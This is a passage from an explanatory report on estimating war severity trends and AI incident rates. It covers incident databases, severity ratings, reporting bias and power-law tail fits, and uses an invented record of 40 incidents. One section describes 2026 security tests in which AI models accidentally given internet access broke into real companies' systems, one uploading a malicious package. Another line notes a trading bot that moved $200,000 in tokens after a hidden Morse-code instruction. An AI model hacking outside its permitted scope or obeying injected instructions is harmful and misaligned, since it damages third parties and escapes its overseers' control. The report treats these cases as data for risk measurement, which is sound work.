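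The typical war in Project Mars was slightly deadlier after 1950 than before. But for the interstate wars in Correlates of War, Hjort's median falls from 11,808 battle deaths before 1945 to 5,330 afterwards. The two datasets probably differ because Project Mars adds many small nineteenth-century wars, which lower the earlier median. There is therefore much better support for the claim that wars have become less frequent than for the claim that they have become smaller.

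### Deaths per head

The evidence for a decline becomes stronger when researchers divide each war's deaths by world population, as Pinker and several others do. The result approximates the chance that a random person alive at the time would die in the war. Both absolute and relative figures can be useful, as with murder. In 2018, India had more than twelve times as many homicides as El Salvador, but its homicide rate was less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's.

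van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, shows how much the choice matters. The study covers 570 interstate and civil wars from 1816 to 2007. For each possible date, it estimates the probability that the share of wars above a given size has fallen, and then averages over nine sizes. With absolute deaths, the average never exceeds 0.37. With deaths per head, it rises above 0.66 in 1940 and peaks in 1947. Van Weezel treats 0.66 as the point at which a decline becomes likely.

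These averages probably understate the evidence for a decline. Every war on the list reaches the smallest of the nine sizes, 1,000 deaths, so the probability for that size is always zero. This lowers the average expected with no change from 0.5 to about 0.44. The estimate for the later period also includes the earlier wars, which dilutes any difference between the periods. But both problems affect both measures, so they don't explain the gap between the measures.

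Population growth explains much of it. World population grew nearly sixfold between 1823 and 2003. If absolute war sizes had kept the same distribution, with an α of 1.53, wars above any fixed number of deaths per head would have become about 2.5 times rarer. War severity would then have declined sharply relative to population without changing in absolute terms. If war sizes had instead grown in proportion to population, wars above any fixed death toll would have become much more common.

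Critics object that a fall in the share of the world's population killed in war is little comfort if the number of deaths stays high, an argument that Fagan and colleagues credit to Robert Epstein and to Cirillo and Taleb. Another objection, a statistical one, is that dividing by world population assumes that wars should grow in proportion to it. A border war between two small countries doesn't become deadlier because more people live on other continents. Braumoeller preferred to divide by the population of the countries at war, which avoids this problem but no longer measures the share of humanity killed.

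The opposite assumption, that population has no effect, is also hard to defend, because more people can mean larger armies and more potential conflicts. Richardson's model predicted that the number of wars would rise with world population to the power 0.57, so doubling the population would produce about 48% more wars. He observed a slight decrease instead and cautiously suggested that humanity might have become less warlike.

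Dividing deaths by population can also distort a change-point test. Fagan and colleagues found in simulations that a sudden change in population growth could create, move or hide a change point. They suspect that rapid population growth in the 1950s affected the date they estimated for a change after the Second World War. Absolute deaths are the natural measure for estimating the return period of a war that kills a given number of people, but a forecaster should still allow for the possibility that a larger population makes such wars more likely.

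### Better military medicine

Battle deaths can fall even if fighting does not. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that military medicine has improved, so many soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them. Some wars may also be missing from the lists because better care kept their battle deaths below 1,000.

If medicine halved the deaths in every war, α would stay the same, since every war's size would shrink by the same factor. But with an α of 1.53, the formula for exceedance rates implies that the number of wars above any fixed death toll would fall by about 31%. A modest decline in large wars could therefore reflect better treatment of the wounded, even if states fought as often and escalated as far as before.

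Spagat and colleagues accept that the effect is real, at least for richer countries, but they see it as one cause of the decline. They compare the decline with the fall in maternal mortality, which was real even though it came largely from better medicine and organisation. This is reasonable for counting deaths but less helpful for predicting a giant war, which might overwhelm the hospitals and evacuation systems that save lives in smaller ones.

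They also point out that counting only battle deaths misses a much larger improvement. Disease killed more American soldiers than enemy action did in every major US war before the Second World War. Civilian deaths can be far higher still. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China probably killed tens of millions of people, yet Project Mars records only about 100,000 killed in action. Counting all war deaths might reveal a larger decline, but no consistent record of them covers the past two centuries.

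### How much weight to give a decline

Historians offer reasons for a change around 1950 that do not depend on death counts. Spagat and colleagues draw on work by Robert Jervis and others who see the Korean War as a turning point in the Cold War. North Korea tried to conquer the South, and then American-led forces tried to conquer the North. Both attempts failed, with enormous losses. Afterwards the major powers mostly accepted the existing borders between their blocs, and American planners began to take limited war seriously.

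This account gives a reason for choosing 1950, but earlier studies of many of the same wars had already suggested that date, so the statistical tests are not fully independent. The Korean War also came close to becoming a nuclear war. If restraint depended partly on luck, the calm that followed is weaker evidence of a lasting change.

Data from new wars will settle the question only slowly. For the deadliest quarter of wars in Project Mars, Spagat and colleagues calculate that four new wars between 2012 and 2031 would be enough to prevent a statistically significant slowdown. Five such wars began between 1992 and 2011, and the war in Ukraine is already one of the four.

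A forecaster who is unsure whether war became less severe can average the rates under the two possibilities. Suppose there is an even chance that Hjort's exponent for the years after 1965 is right, with one war as deadly as the Second World War every 3,700 years, and an even chance that nothing has changed, with one every 220 years. The average rate is then about one every 415 years. At 90% confidence in the decline, the average is about one every 1,400 years, and most of that risk comes from the 10% chance that there was no decline.

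## What AI incident records measure

Lists of AI incidents are much less reliable than lists of wars. Their definitions of an incident differ, few entries include a number for deaths or losses, and most entries exist because a journalist wrote about the event.

### Who records AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of harms and near-harms from AI systems in the real world. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before giving the incident a number. On 21 September 2026, its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed Incident 1697.

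The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software gathers news articles, groups those about the same event and classifies the event. The monitor listed about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 and 18,935 by about 10 November. It therefore added roughly 23 entries a day, compared with about 1.5 a day for the AIID in August and September.

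The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and assign each incident a type of risk and a severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker has classified 1,600 incidents. Because it collects no events of its own, an analyst who combined it with the AIID would count the same events twice.

| | Who enters events | What it covers | Years | Latest total |
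|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | The public submits, editors review | Harms and near-harms | Any year | Incident number 1697 (September 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Software, from news articles | Incidents and hazards | 2014 onwards | About 18,935 (November 2026) |
| MIT tracker | A language model classifies AIID reports | Same as the AIID | Same as the AIID | 1,600 |

The AIID's growth partly reflects what its editors choose to research. It added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, according to Atherton, one of its editors, and 148 from May to July 2026. The later *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) warns readers not to treat clusters in a batch as a measure of how often harms occur. At least 15 of the 148 come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. The batch also includes events from as early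 as January 2020.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) classifies an event that caused harm as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, and one that could cause harm as a hazard or a serious hazard. The headline total in the OECD's incident monitor combines incidents and hazards, so it is not a count of harmful events. For example, one September 2026 entry is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI threats.

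Databases also differ in how closely AI must be involved. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) requires four elements, listed in the AI Incident Database's (AIID) *CSETv1 Charts*: an entity, a harm it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. Some AIID incidents fail this test. An OECD entry about ClarityCheck, a face-search company that left more than 9 million facial images open to the public, would probably fail too, because the cause was a misconfigured cloud service and the AI system itself did nothing unusual.

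Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) left the OECD monitor out of their study of 499 incidents, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, because it is automated and defines incidents more broadly than other databases. They also note that the databases they did use define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly, such as a decline in critical thinking, rarely appear. If the worst harm from AI built up slowly, a curve fitted to single incidents would not capture it, however long the record was.

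The mix of incidents is also changing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents. Crashes, scams and fake videos probably have different severity distributions, so a single curve fitted to all of them would describe a mixture whose proportions keep changing.

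### How the severity scales work

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13 kinds of harm, up from ten earlier in 2026. The MIT tracker rates the severity of each kind on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The lowest level also covers incidents with no reported harm of that kind.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which has 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm in ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5.

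Those ten ratings are hard to believe. The research group MIT FutureTech surveyed experts using a closely related version of the scale and gave a range for each level.

| Rating | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Less than $10,000 | No injuries or minor ones |
| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 deaths |
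| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to 1 million deaths |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion or more | More than 1 million deaths |

On this scale, ten incidents with the top rating would have cost at least $1 trillion in total. Either the tracker used different thresholds or the language model overestimated the losses, perhaps by counting a temporary fall in share prices as money lost.

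Such errors matter because top ratings are so rare. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes spot checks of an earlier version of the tracker, which suggested that about 20% of severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's and a few were much further off. If the model gave a 5 to only 1% of the incidents that deserved a 1, it would create about 12 false top ratings, more than the total number of top ratings in the export.

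Human experts do not agree closely either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for each of ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This offers some reassurance about using the models as raters, but the reviewers' low agreement raises doubts about the severity scale. Ten incidents are also too few to show how either people or models rate catastrophes.

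### Why ratings do not give an exponent

The maximum-likelihood formula for α uses the logarithm of the ratio of each event's size to the threshold. A rating only ranks events, so it shows that a 4 is worse than a 3 but not whether it is twice or a hundred times as bad.

Suppose three incidents are rated 3, 4 and 5, and the threshold is 3. If an analyst treats the ratings as sizes, the formula gives an α of about 4.8, a thin tail with a finite mean and variance. If the analyst instead uses the lowest loss in each band ($1 million, $100 million and $100 billion), α is about 1.19, a much fatter tail than wars have. Any increasing set of numbers fits the ratings equally well, so the ratings alone can't determine α. Mylius also cautions that levels are not equivalent across kinds of harm, so a 4 for privacy can't be pooled with a 4 for physical harm.

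Bands with reliable money limits would be more useful, because the share of incidents in each band shows how quickly the tail falls. In the June export, at most 332 incidents have a direct financial rating of 2 or more, and ten have a 5. The lower limits for these ratings are $10,000 and $100 billion, a 10-million-fold difference. A power law that matches both counts has an α of at most 1.22, so losses at least ten times larger would be at most about 40% rarer. Errors in the top ratings are a more likely explanation than AI losses having such a tail.

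### How many records state deaths or money

Fitting a severity distribution requires quantities, such as the number of people killed or the money lost. CSET's researchers looked for deaths and financial losses when they coded incidents by hand. In their early sample of 100, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes, eight incidents involved a death, but the field for deaths records only whether anyone died, not how many. Another field gives the financial cost if a source reported one. CSET later coded nearly 300 incidents under a revised scheme, but it stopped this work in June 2024.

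If 8% of all 1,697 numbered incidents involved a death, there would be about 136 fatal ones, or between 60 and 260 after allowing for the small sample behind the 8% figure. That might be enough to fit a distribution if the death tolls ranged from one to many thousands. Most fatal AI incidents probably killed one person or a few, so they would be of little use for estimating the far tail.

Sums of money are also scarce. The AIID's incident titles are a rough guide, although the news reports behind them may give more figures. Of the 122 titles from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, seven state an amount:

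- about $2,000, $13,000 and $14,000 in three scams that targeted individuals
- £140,000 and nearly $1 million in two cryptocurrency scams
- $200,000 in tokens that a trading bot transferred after a hidden instruction in Morse code
- $75 million in proceeds of scam networks linked to one AI platform.

The last item combines the proceeds of many frauds, while most of the others are losses to a single victim. It accounts for about 98% of the total, which makes the tail look very fat. If an analyst split it into separate scams, the largest loss on the list would be about $1 million. Seven amounts would be far too few anyway, since Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 events above the threshold.

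### News reports and mandatory reports in California

Autonomous vehicles are one of the few AI technologies for which news-based incident records can be checked against mandatory ones. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIID with these reports, which it treats as the best available approximation to the truth.

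The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025, which the researchers count as 85 months, although it is only 74. The AIID recorded at most four vehicle incidents in any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The monthly totals had a correlation of 0.12, so either series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow news coverage doesn't explain the weak match, because shifting the AIID series by up to six months never made the correlation statistically significant. A two-month shift raised it to 0.20.

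Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the number of incidents and its recent trend. The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

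Perfect agreement would give 1. The AIID and California series could have agreed in at most 46% of months, because the AIID had no incidents in the other 54% and the method puts such months in a phase that never occurs in the California series.

A search for change points found three in the AIID series and five in California's, and only two coincided. The clearest disagreement came after October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations, which took many of the vehicles off the roads. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average number of vehicle incidents rose over the following six months, so someone who relied on it would have concluded that the roads were becoming more dangerous.

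Monthly mileage data are available for December 2020 to November 2024. In that period, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents per month was almost flat. The rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, which would roughly halve it over four years, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The 95% interval implied by the p-value runs from a much steeper decline to a moderate increase, so the data can't show whether the vehicles became safer.

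Abraham and colleagues nevertheless infer that growing use, rather than growing risk, drove the number of incidents, which is plausible but weakly supported. The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. The AIID includes events other than collisions, such as a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, so some of the disagreement with the mandatory reports comes from different definitions rather than gaps in news coverage.

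### Risk, exposure and reporting

The California figures show why a raw count is hard to interpret. The expected number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × risk per unit of exposure × chance that an incident is recorded

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in a year and has two incidents per million miles. Half of its 20 incidents reach the database, which gains ten entries. A few years later, the fleet drives 40 million miles in a year with one incident per million, but reporters have lost interest and only a quarter of its 40 incidents are recorded. The database again gains ten entries, even though the risk per mile has halved and the total number of incidents has doubled.

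Most AI systems have no equivalent of miles driven. In a second case study, on deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight face-swapping tools on the software site GitHub. They measured public attention by Google searches. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the model predicted 88% more recorded incidents, though the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). From February to September 2025 the AIID averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the study. That rate was close to the historical average relative to the tools' popularity. The researchers could not tell whether deepfakes had become less risky or whether their measure of exposure had grown too fast.

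The OECD divides its count of incidents by the total number of AI news events, and that share has fallen. But that total measures how much journalists write about AI, not how much people use it.

Recent months can look safer than they were because incidents take time to appear in any record. This effect is stronger for kinds of incident with longer delays. Vehicle incidents in the AIID had an average delay of 170 days, while half of deepfake incidents since 2021 appeared within a day.

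### When larger incidents are more likely to be recorded

If the database records the same fraction of incidents at every size, the fitted α is still correct. Only the yearly rate is too low, and a single multiplier would fix it. But journalists are more likely to cover a loss of $100 million than one of $10,000. If the chance of being recorded rises with size as x^β, the density of recorded incidents falls as x^(−(α − β)), so the fitted exponent is too low by β and the tail looks fatter than it is.

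In the table, 1,000 incidents a year each cost at least $10,000, and the true α is 2. The database captures 1% of incidents that cost $10,000, 10% of those that cost $1 million and all that cost $100 million or more, so β is 0.5 below $100 million.

| Loss, at least | True incidents per year | Recorded per year | Predicted by a power law fitted to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
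| $1 million | 10 | 1.9 | 2 |
| $100 million | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $10 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The fitted α is about 1.5, and the curve closely matches the recorded incidents up to $1 million, a range that contains nearly all the data. A goodness-of-fit test would probably not reveal a problem. But the curve implies a $10 billion loss every 50 years, when the true return period is 1,000 years. The same record understates the frequency of small incidents by a factor of 50 and leads to an estimate for extreme ones that is 20 times too high.

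Raising the threshold to $100 million would remove the bias, because the record is complete above that size, but it would leave only one incident every ten years to fit.

Reporting could also bias α in the other direction. A company that suffers a very large loss has more reason to keep it secret, and if large losses were less likely to become public, the tail would look too thin. News value also depends on more than money. In the MIT export, 78% of incidents have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm, so most entered the AIID for some other reason. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain for AI losses.

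Severity ratings can reflect publicity too. Abraham and colleagues used a rating of national-security impact as a stand-in for severity in their vehicle study. None of the 75 incidents was rated "severe", not even those in which people died. Only three were rated "substantial", including allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

### The 2026 security tests

In 2026, AI models from several developers entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases involving Anthropic's Claude models. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reports a similar case at Meta ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another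 company during testing", August 2026), and The Indian Express reports one at Google ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", September 2026).

Google's case is one incident if an analyst counts breakouts and three if the analyst counts victims. With Anthropic's four and Meta's one, the total is six or eight. If the same configuration error caused all of Anthropic's cases, an analyst who counts causes would get a total of three.

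Including companies' own records makes the range of incident counts much wider. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September when it introduced a system for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what its developers intended (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Ten days later, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cited an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies. This is many times the number that the AIID has collected from all developers, but most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

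Related cases may share a model, a test design or a mistake, so counting them separately creates the same problem as splitting the Second World War into five wars.

Severity is just as hard to measure. The MIT scale rates the harm from each incident, so a break-in that caused little damage would get a low score. CSET's early scale also counts harm that nearly occurred, so an incident that almost disrupted national infrastructure could be rated "severe" or "critical". When reports did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues coded the worst case they could imagine. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and the researchers assumed the decision was wrong.

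An analyst who scores the malicious package by its actual damage would probably leave it out of a tail fit, because it would fall below the threshold. Scoring it by potential damage requires a guess about how many people might have installed it and what it could have done to their systems. With so few large incidents on record, a few such guesses could determine the estimate of α. It is safer to leave near misses out of the severity fit and use them to estimate how often tests fail to contain a model. That estimate would need the total number of test runs, including those where nothing went wrong.

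CSET's later scheme distinguishes between developers testing a system in controlled conditions and in operational conditions. Anthropic's cases could go in either category, because the testers thought the conditions were controlled, but the companies' systems were real.

### What mandatory reporting requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The article was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission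 proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

In the United States, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, and they must report the most serious crashes within five days. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers developers of the most advanced models. According to TIME, only the most serious incidents meet the legal thresholds for reporting.

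A high reporting threshold need not prevent estimates of extreme risks, because a tail fit needs complete reporting only above its own threshold. If companies comply, mandatory reports could remove most of the bias that comes from news coverage. But "serious harm to property" is a category, like a rating, so estimating α would also require the amount lost or the number of people killed in each incident.

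Recorded incidents would jump when mandatory reporting began, even if risk and exposure stayed the same. An analyst should treat that date as a known change in the chance that an incident is recorded, and avoid fitting one constant rate to the data from before and after it.

Article 73 does not oblige authorities to publish the reports they receive. It applies to high-risk systems already on the market, so it would probably not cover a developer's security test of a general-purpose model. Abraham and colleagues recommend extending Article 73 to all types of incident, with a common classification and legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. Neither Article 73 nor the federal crash order requires companies to report how much their systems are used. California's rules for autonomous-vehicle tests do, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate a rate per mile there.

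## Estimating severe-incident rates from a short AI record

Nobody appears to have published a tail fit to deaths or financial losses from AI incidents. Researchers have fitted curves to related quantities, such as how much news coverage an incident receives and how serious errors in tests are, but none of these fits gives the exponent a forecaster needs.

### What researchers have fitted so far

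Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, used software to sort 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents. They fitted a power law to the number of reports per incident and got an exponent α of about 2.53. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, and the largest had 151. The exponent describes how unevenly news coverage is distributed across incidents. A fake video of a celebrity can attract more reports than a fatal accident, so the same exponent need not apply to deaths or financial losses.

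The largest values in this distribution may also depend on how the software grouped reports. It looked for matches among the 150 most similar reports in each of two searches, and a report could join a group only if it matched every report already there. The largest group has 151 reports, one more than the search limit, so the limit may have prevented larger groups. A looser rule that Zhang and colleagues tried first put more than 260,000 reports into one group.

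In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) studied the severity of errors instead, putting 10,000 factual questions to 21 language models with downloadable weights. AI judges scored each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication), and three people checked a sample of 519 answers. Of five candidate curves, a stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models. This curve can fall more slowly than an exponential but still falls faster than a power law. A power law with a cut-off fitted best for four models, an exponential for the other four, and a pure power law for none.

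These scores stop at 4, so they can't show how fast the tail of real losses falls. They are also based on the answer rather than its consequences, so a fabricated court ruling gets a high score whether or not a lawyer relies on it.

In a test more relevant to forecasting, Wang fitted a curve to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance (correlation 0.44), but they were well below the true number for 17 of the 21 models and well above it for none. The slope of the curve hardly changed on hard questions, but there were more errors at every level of severity. A forecast based on past AI incidents could also be too low if people now give AI systems harder tasks than before.

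Giudici and colleagues used ratings of real incidents, but they measured how concentrated the ratings are and did not fit a tail. Insurance claims would be a better source of dollar amounts. However, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that no files of settled claims exist yet for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They simulated losses instead and used 31 public cases to set the dollar scale, so a tail fitted to those losses would largely reproduce their assumptions.

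Real claims data will not show the full size of the largest losses, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts current limits for AI cover in the tens of millions of dollars. A claims file might therefore show that a loss passed $50 million but not whether it reached $1 billion.

The closest published fit covers cyberattacks and software failures of all kinds. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, found more than 150 events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that each hit at least two organisations. They measured size by the number of victims, partly because policy limits hide the largest losses. The fitted α is 1.74, and the data are consistent with a power law (p = 0.52), although a log-normal fits about as well.

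For an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, Henderson and colleagues give an average return period of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and averaged the return periods. The average is misleadingly long because a few versions with thin tails gave enormous return periods. Combining their exponent with their return period of 4.2 years for an event as large as MOVEit gives about 127 years for the larger event.

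### An invented record of 40 incidents

Because no suitable AI data exist, the following example uses an invented record. Over eight years, 40 AI incidents each cost at least $1 million. They occur at a steady five per year, and the maximum-likelihood formula gives an α of 2.0. A $1 billion incident is 1,000 times the threshold, so its exceedance rate is

λ($1 billion) = 5 × 1,000^(−(2.0 − 1)) = 0.005 per year

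or one every 200 years. The standard error of α is 1/√40, or 0.16, which gives a 95% interval of 1.69 to 2.31. The return period is about 24 years at the lower end and 1,700 years at the upper end.

This record of 40 incidents above $1 million is already generous, since the sample of 122 titles from the AI Incident Database contained only one amount that large. The largest of 40 such incidents would typically cost about $58 million, so estimating the rate of $1 billion losses means extrapolating to a loss 17 times larger.

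### When exposure doubles every year

The estimate of 200 years assumes that people used AI equally often in all eight years. Suppose instead that exposure doubled every year while the risk per unit of use stayed the same. The 40 incidents would then be bunched towards the end of the record:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

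Half of the incidents occurred in the last year, so the current rate is 20 per year rather than five, and the return period of a $1 billion incident at today's exposure is 50 years. A forecast for the next decade also depends on how exposure changes.

| Exposure in the next ten years | Expected $1 billion incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the average of the past eight years | 0.05 | 5% |
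| Stays at last year's level | 0.2 | 18% |
| Doubles for three years, then stays level | 1.4 | 75% |
| Doubles every year | 41 | almost 100% |

Every row uses the same severity distribution. Ten years of doubling raises the expected number from 0.05 to about 41, a much larger change than moving α from one end of its 95% interval to the other.

The growth rate is also hard to estimate from so few incidents. Estimating it from the dates of the 40 incidents would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold growth per year. If growth continued for a decade, the expected number of $1 billion incidents would be about 4 at the lower rate and 400 at the higher one.

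Steady doubling is unlikely to last that long. By the tenth year, it would produce more than 20,000 incidents a year costing at least $1 million each, and companies and governments would probably have intervened well before then. Henderson and colleagues point out that during the NotPetya cyberattack, companies that the malware had not yet reached switched off their computers to avoid it. But a forecaster has to judge when such a reaction would begin, because it can't be estimated from the 40 past incidents.

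### Refitting the invented record

Smaller changes to the record also matter. Each row of the table changes the original record in one way, except that the third row also assumes exposure doubled every year. The ranges reflect only uncertainty in α.

| Change to the record | Incidents | α | Return period of $1 billion | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2.00 | 200 years | 24 to 1,700 |
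| First four years dropped | 20 | 2.00 | 200 years | 10 to 4,100 |
| First four years dropped, exposure doubling | 38 | 2.00 | 105 years | 12 to 950 |
| One $1 billion incident added | 41 | 1.87 | 82 years | 13 to 520 |
| Half of incidents under $10 million unreported | 22 | 1.83 | 110 years | 10 to 1,200 |

Dropping the first four years of a steady record leaves the estimate the same but makes it much less precise. When exposure has been doubling, those years contain only about two of the 40 incidents, so dropping them loses almost no information about α. The average yearly rate nearly doubles but is still less than half the current rate.

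Adding one $1 billion incident to the record cuts the estimated return period for incidents of that size from 200 years to 82. A simple count would give one such incident in eight years. The fitted curve moves much less because the other 40 incidents keep α near 2.

The last row shows the effect of the reporting bias described earlier. About 36 of the 40 incidents cost less than $10 million. If half of those go unrecorded, 22 incidents remain, yet the estimated rate of $1 billion incidents almost doubles. Raising the threshold to $10 million would avoid the bias but leave only four incidents and a standard error of 0.5.

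### Which quantities the record can show

The examples all use the same general formula for the rate of severe incidents in year t:

rate(t) = risk per unit × exposure(t) × tail probability(t)

Here the risk per unit includes only incidents above the threshold, and the tail probability is the share of those incidents that reach the size of interest.

If reporting is consistent, an analyst can estimate the product of risk and exposure from the number of incidents each year. Separating the two requires an outside measure of use, and estimating future exposure requires a forecast. The sizes of the incidents give the tail probability up to about the largest loss on record.

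Trout and colleagues tried to make this separation for recent AI models. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, as in the invented record, while their index of use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years.

The two trends need not continue together, so the same past counts are compatible with very different forecasts. If use kept growing at that pace but the risk per unit stopped falling, the number of incidents would grow 4.5-fold a year. If the risk kept falling but use only doubled each year, the number of incidents would shrink by about 11% a year.

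However, the evidence for falling risk is weak. It consists of three yearly data points from an insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose index combines news reports of harm with lawsuits and banned accounts. When the company left out one data series at a time, the 2025 ratio of incidents to use ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level.

The result also depends heavily on which measures the analyst compares. Incidents in the AI Incident Database per dollar of business spending on access to AI models fell to 9% of their starting level over the two years. OpenAI's content-moderation reports and actions per ChatGPT message fell only to 88%, but over a single year.

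The risk of some kinds of incident has clearly changed over time. In their deepfake study, Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents, adjusted for exposure and media attention, jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The raw count stayed near zero throughout 2022 and rose sharply only in 2023, so an analyst using only the raw count would have dated the change a year late.

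The estimated rate also depends on the unit of exposure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, distinguishes among everything an activity puts at risk, the part an AI system influenced, the decisions a failure affected, and the decisions that led to harm. The framework also subtracts the losses that would have occurred without the AI system, so the result can be negative if people's mistakes caused larger losses before.

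Developers can estimate part of the risk per unit before any incident occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability p that a language model responds to a given query with a particular harmful behaviour. This probability is often tiny but not zero, so a behaviour that never appears in a small test may appear among millions of users. They converted each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

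In one study, researchers used 900 test queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) obtained reliable forecasts in a similar test with 7,725 queries. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so the new queries may have closely resembled the tested ones.

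Both methods assume that future users will ask the same mix of questions. They forecast how often a harmful output occurs but not how much damage it causes, so they can't supply the tail probability.

### How new capabilities change the exponent

The exponent α reflects how easily a loss grows. When α is 2.0, one in ten incidents that reach a given size grows at least tenfold. Suppose companies let AI agents make larger payments and change more systems without approval, and this raises the share to one in five. α would then fall to 1.7. A $1 billion loss is three tenfold steps above the $1 million threshold, so the share of incidents that reach it would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 125. At five incidents a year, the return period would drop from 200 years to 25.

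New capabilities could also raise α. If monitoring software stopped more failures before they spread, fewer small losses would become large ones. Whether α rises or falls depends on how quickly companies improve their safeguards compared with how much authority they give to AI systems.

Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail of AI incident severity is getting fatter. In 2022, the best-known AI incident was an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false claims in AI search results, which it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families were also suing AI companies over deaths.

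Such a sequence is weak evidence that the exponent has changed, because records tend to rise whenever incidents become more common. With an α of 2.0, the typical size of a year's largest incident is proportional to the number of incidents that year. If that number doubles every year, the largest loss in a year will typically be eight times as high after three years, even if the severity distribution stays the same.

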